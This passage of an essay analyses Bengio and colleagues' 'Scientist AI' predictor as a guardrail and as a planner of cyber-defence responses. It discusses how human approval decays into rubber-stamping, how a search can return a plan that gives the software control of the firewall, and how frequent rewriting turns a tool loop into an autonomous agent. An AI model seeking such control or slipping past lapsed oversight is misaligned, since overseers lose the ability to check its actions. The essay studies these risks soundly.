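This is less reassuring for a security team than for the chatbot's users, because a single mistake about a new attack can let an intruder in. The theorem covers coordinated errors, but the paper explicitly excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

The paper also sets out requirements and proofs but no working system. For now, a company would have to use an ordinary language model as its predictor. Bengio and colleagues planned in 2025 to start by adapting existing models.

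They give the Scientist AI's role as a guardrail particular attention. It estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm, under every plausible reading of the safety rules, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. They add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. In the 2026 version, which applies the idea to the Predictor's own answers, the guardrail withholds an answer if

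```
log-odds of harm if released  −  log-odds of harm if withheld  ≥  α
```

where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and people choose α. The same rule could apply to an action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. If the Predictor puts the chance of a serious outage at 1% without the patch and 2% with it, the difference is 0.70, and a guardrail with α set at 0.5 would block the patch.

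A guardrail restrains an AI only if its operator installs one, and criminals have no reason to. The 2025 paper concedes that a safe, agentic superintelligence may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue AI that nobody restrains, because laws and treaties can't remove the danger entirely. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of agents built around the Predictor to future work. It also accepts that a system can be agentic as a whole even if its Predictor is not.

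The procedure below extends the proposal by Bengio and colleagues. The three main uses they list do not include designing a company's responses to outside attackers.

### A procedure for designing responses

A security team could use a predictor like this:

1. People list the attacks they expect and the responses they are willing to allow.
2. They ask the predictor how likely each bad outcome is for every pair of attack and response.
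3. They set a cost for each outcome, and ordinary code works out the average loss for each response.
4. They examine the best-scoring response, try it on a test network, and approve or reject it.
5. When the trigger fires, fixed code carries out the approved response.

Suppose the trigger is that the payroll clerk's account logs in from abroad and opens unfamiliar servers. The predictor gives a 50% chance that the clerk really is abroad, 35% that an intruder has her account and no other, and 15% that an intruder has a second account as well. Theft of the payroll data would cost $200,000. With invented but plausible estimates, the company gets this table:

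| Response | Chance of theft if the intruder has one account | Chance of theft if he has two | Cost of the response | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for an analyst | 60% | 80% | $0 | $66,000 |
| Disable the account | 5% | 60% | $500 | $22,000 |
| Disable it and isolate the servers it reached | 2% | 10% | $20,000 | $24,400 |

For disabling the account, the calculation is:

```
200,000 × (0.35 × 0.05  +  0.15 × 0.60)  +  500  =  22,000
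```

Disabling the account is the slightly better option. The predictor supplies only the probabilities. It never receives the cost of a theft and has no connection to the firewall or the account directory.

The case for relying on this procedure instead of an autonomous defender has four premises:

1. Speed requires automatic execution, but not a choice made during the attack.
2. A predictor can estimate beforehand how well each response will work.
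3. Picking the response with the best score adds no agency.
4. Prepared responses to expected attacks, plus a safe default for everything else, are enough.

### Speed without a fresh choice

The premise about speed is the strongest of the four, because fixed responses already act within seconds. But the first response may fail, and then somebody has to design another. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to people who supervise machines. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. The procedure avoids this problem only for responses that people approved before the attack. If the predictor needs a minute to score a new response and people need four hours to approve it, a faster predictor saves at most one minute out of 241.

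The premise therefore holds as long as the attack stays within the branches prepared in advance. Once it goes beyond them, the company has to wait for people to choose a response or let software choose one.

### Forecasts that change what attackers do

The estimates in the table assume that attackers don't know which response the company has chosen. If they find out that it only disables the account, more of them will get a second account before they start. Suppose the share with two accounts rises from 15% to 30%, and the share with one falls to 20%. Disabling the account then costs $38,500 on average, while disabling it and isolating the servers costs $26,800, so the company switches to isolation. Attackers now have little reason to get a second account, the share with two drops back to 15%, and disabling the account alone looks cheaper again.

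Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem the name "performative prediction" in 2020. Forecasting 15% leads the company to a response that makes the figure 30%, while forecasting 30% leads it to one that makes the figure 15%. A forecast *q* is consistent only if

```
q  =  probability of the event, given that people act on the forecast q
```

There may be several forecasts that stay correct after the defence acts on them, or none. In this case there is none, because any forecast makes one response look better, and the attackers' reaction to that response makes the forecast wrong.

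The company can avoid this problem by asking instead what would happen if it adopted a given response and attackers had time to learn about it. Disabling only the account would then cost $38,500, and doing both would cost $24,400, so it should also isolate the servers. This is the reasoning used in a Stackelberg game, with the predictor estimating how the attackers would react. The 2026 design suits this approach because the Predictor has to learn to answer questions about the effects of its own released forecasts.

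One safeguard in the 2025 paper would do harm here. The paper suggests asking questions as if the AI's answer could have no effect on the world, to rule out self-fulfilling forecasts. That makes sense for an election forecast, but a company about to act on the answer would get an accurate description of attackers who face a different defence.

Sometimes more than one forecast is consistent with the effects of making it. For example, if attackers could read the company's forecasts, a prediction that they will go elsewhere might persuade them to, and a prediction that they will come might attract them. Something has to choose between these forecasts. Bengio and colleagues give that choice to the code around the Predictor, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. The system as a whole therefore still makes the choice, even though the Predictor doesn't.

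A predictor that forecasts how attackers will respond also has to model agents who plan, deceive and adapt. Bengio and colleagues argue that predicting such behaviour is different from engaging in it, much as a criminologist can understand fraud without committing it. Gwern is more doubtful, noting that GPT-3 could already imitate agents well after learning only to predict text.

Misuse is the more immediate danger, because a good prediction of a skilled intruder's next move is also useful to an intruder. The company's finished table shows which response fails most often and against whom, so it needs as much protection as the administrators' passwords.

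The accuracy of the forecasts is also uncertain. The 2026 paper's claims about accuracy apply in the limit of enough data and computing power, but there is no data on a new method of attack until somebody uses it. Until then, a predictor can at best indicate that its forecast is uncertain. This is still useful, since a company can prefer responses that work reasonably well across all the plausible estimates.

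### Choosing the best score

Holden Karnofsky, whom Gwern quotes, is a well-known defender of the premise that selection adds no agency. He compares a tool to Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. By this standard the payroll company has a tool, because its table does nothing until somebody approves a response.

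Gwern replies that a tool intelligent enough to find good plans will contain its own planner, which may itself be dangerous. This objection is stronger when there are more plans to search. Choosing the response with the best forecast from three that people wrote takes only arithmetic. But if software can assemble any ten-step playbook from 20 possible actions, there are 20^10, or about ten trillion, playbooks, and searching them for the one with the best forecast is planning in the ordinary sense of the word.

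A large search also tends to find the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor badly overrates one playbook in 10,000, a list of three will almost certainly include none of the overrated ones, but a list of a million will include about a hundred, and these are likely to rank highest. Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that asking even a Scientist AI for plans could bring back some of the dangers of goal-seeking, including plans that exploit loopholes in the safety rules.

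*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a search can go wrong. The best plan uses its owner's resources as effectively as possible, and those resources include the AI. A search for the best way to protect the payroll might therefore return "give this software control of the firewall", simply because that plan has the best forecast. The company can prevent this by fixing the list of permitted actions in advance, but it will then miss any good response that nobody thought to list.

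Gwern also argues that agents will be better at predicting. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can do at least as well as a tool, and better whenever acting helps it learn. Roh and colleagues' planner, for example, sent requests to a test copy of each application. For scientific research, Bengio and colleagues propose that the AI suggest the experiments that would most reduce its uncertainty and that people carry them out. Similarly, if the forecasts depend heavily on whether an intruder can keep a second account, a security team can test this on a practice network and add the result to the data. This is slower than letting an agent explore, but there is usually time before an attack.

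A harder objection comes from Kenton and colleagues' analysis of a common AI design, the actor-critic system. A critic estimates the reward each action will bring but doesn't act itself, and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues show that the two jointly influence the world, so someone who modelled the critic as the only agent could wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to do so.

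The company's predictor resembles the critic, and the code that picks the lowest cost resembles the actor. Unlike a critic, which learns from the rewards that follow its own advice, a Predictor under consequence-invariant training may not be selected for the effects of its answers. But Bengio and colleagues allow later training data to include, as ordinary observations, what happened after people used those answers. If disabling accounts stopped working, the next Predictor would presumably rate it worse, and the code would pick something else. The loop as a whole would adapt to the effects of its own actions and pass the test, even if the Predictor had no goals.

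The premise therefore does not hold for the loop, though it may hold for the predictor. The design still has an advantage over an autonomous defender, because its goal is in a short table of costs that the head of security can read and change, not in a model's weights.

People are agents, so any loop that includes them can pass the test for agency. A more informative question is whether the loop would still pass without them. Gwern expects people to check a tool's answers less the more they trust it, until approval becomes a formality. In chess contests where people played with computer help, they at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, including mouse slips.

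A tired reviewer is likely to approve whatever is at the top of the list. If the head of security has approved the last 200 proposals unchanged, the software would probably have done the same things without her, so it is in effect making the decisions. The company can test its reviewers by occasionally submitting proposals with deliberate faults and counting how many they catch.

### Attacks that nobody listed

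The premise of a safe default is easier to defend for a guardrail than for a network. The 2026 guardrail withholds the answer in cases of doubt, and Bengio and colleagues say their analysis assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. They say the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding carries its own risks. Blocking the software patch, for example, avoids a possible outage but leaves a flaw open to attackers.

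A company with an intruder in its network has no default response as harmless as silence, and whether full isolation is an acceptable default depends on how much harm it does. If isolation costs $100,000 each time and reliably prevents a $2 million loss, it is worth using whenever the chance of a serious unlisted attack is above 5%. A hospital that would endanger patients by disconnecting its machines might need to be nearly certain of such an attack first.

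The default also needs a trigger. The company could ask the predictor beforehand which combinations of alerts would fit none of the listed attacks, and have fixed code run the default when one of them appears. But the predictor has the least data for these forecasts, and an attack that sets off no alerts won't trigger the default at all. The premise is most convincing for a company that can tolerate a day offline. It gets weaker as attackers find new methods more easily, because the default then has to run more often.

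### The rewriting interval

A company can respond to new methods by running the whole procedure more often. The rewriting interval is the time between one version of the rules and the next. The length of an attack divided by this interval is the number of times the rules will change during the attack.

The table compares the average criminal's 29-minute breakout time with GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours against Zero Energy, and gives the number of rewrites during each:

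| Rewriting interval | During 29 minutes | During 15.4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.0007 | 0.02 |
| 1 day | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 15 |
| 1 minute | 29 | 924 |
| 10 seconds | 174 | 5,544 |

When the number is well below one, the attacker will probably face the same rules throughout, and the response is fully fixed. When it is well above one, the defence can change in reaction to that particular attacker. Rules rewritten every hour are therefore close to fixed against a fast criminal but adaptive against a slow, persistent AI.

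The loop is an agent only if the results of earlier responses influence the next version. A feed that only adds newly reported addresses is therefore not an agent, however short the interval between updates. A long interval doesn't stop a loop from being an agent. If the cost table counts thefts but not wasted time, a monthly loop could tighten the rules year after year until staff could barely log in, though they would have a month to complain about each step before the next one.

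Human approval does not work when new versions come very frequently. A new version every minute would mean 1,440 proposals a day, which would take 240 hours to review at ten minutes each. The company would have to drop the approval step or let reviewers approve proposals without properly checking them.

The predictor, the cost table and the selection code produce a playbook for people to approve when they are run once a month. With no other change to the procedure, they act as an autonomous defender if they are run every ten seconds on live logs, where they forecast the outcome of each response, carry out the best one, observe the result and start again. Bengio and colleagues describe the same conversion in the 2025 paper, where a Scientist AI becomes an agent if somebody keeps feeding its outputs and new observations into the next question.

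If rules go out of date faster, companies will face pressure to move in that direction, and Gwern expects competition to favour whoever removes the slow human step. A company that wants to keep its responses fixed could set a minimum time between rewrites in each pre-authorization, alongside the scope and duration, so that nobody can shorten it without the owner's agreement.
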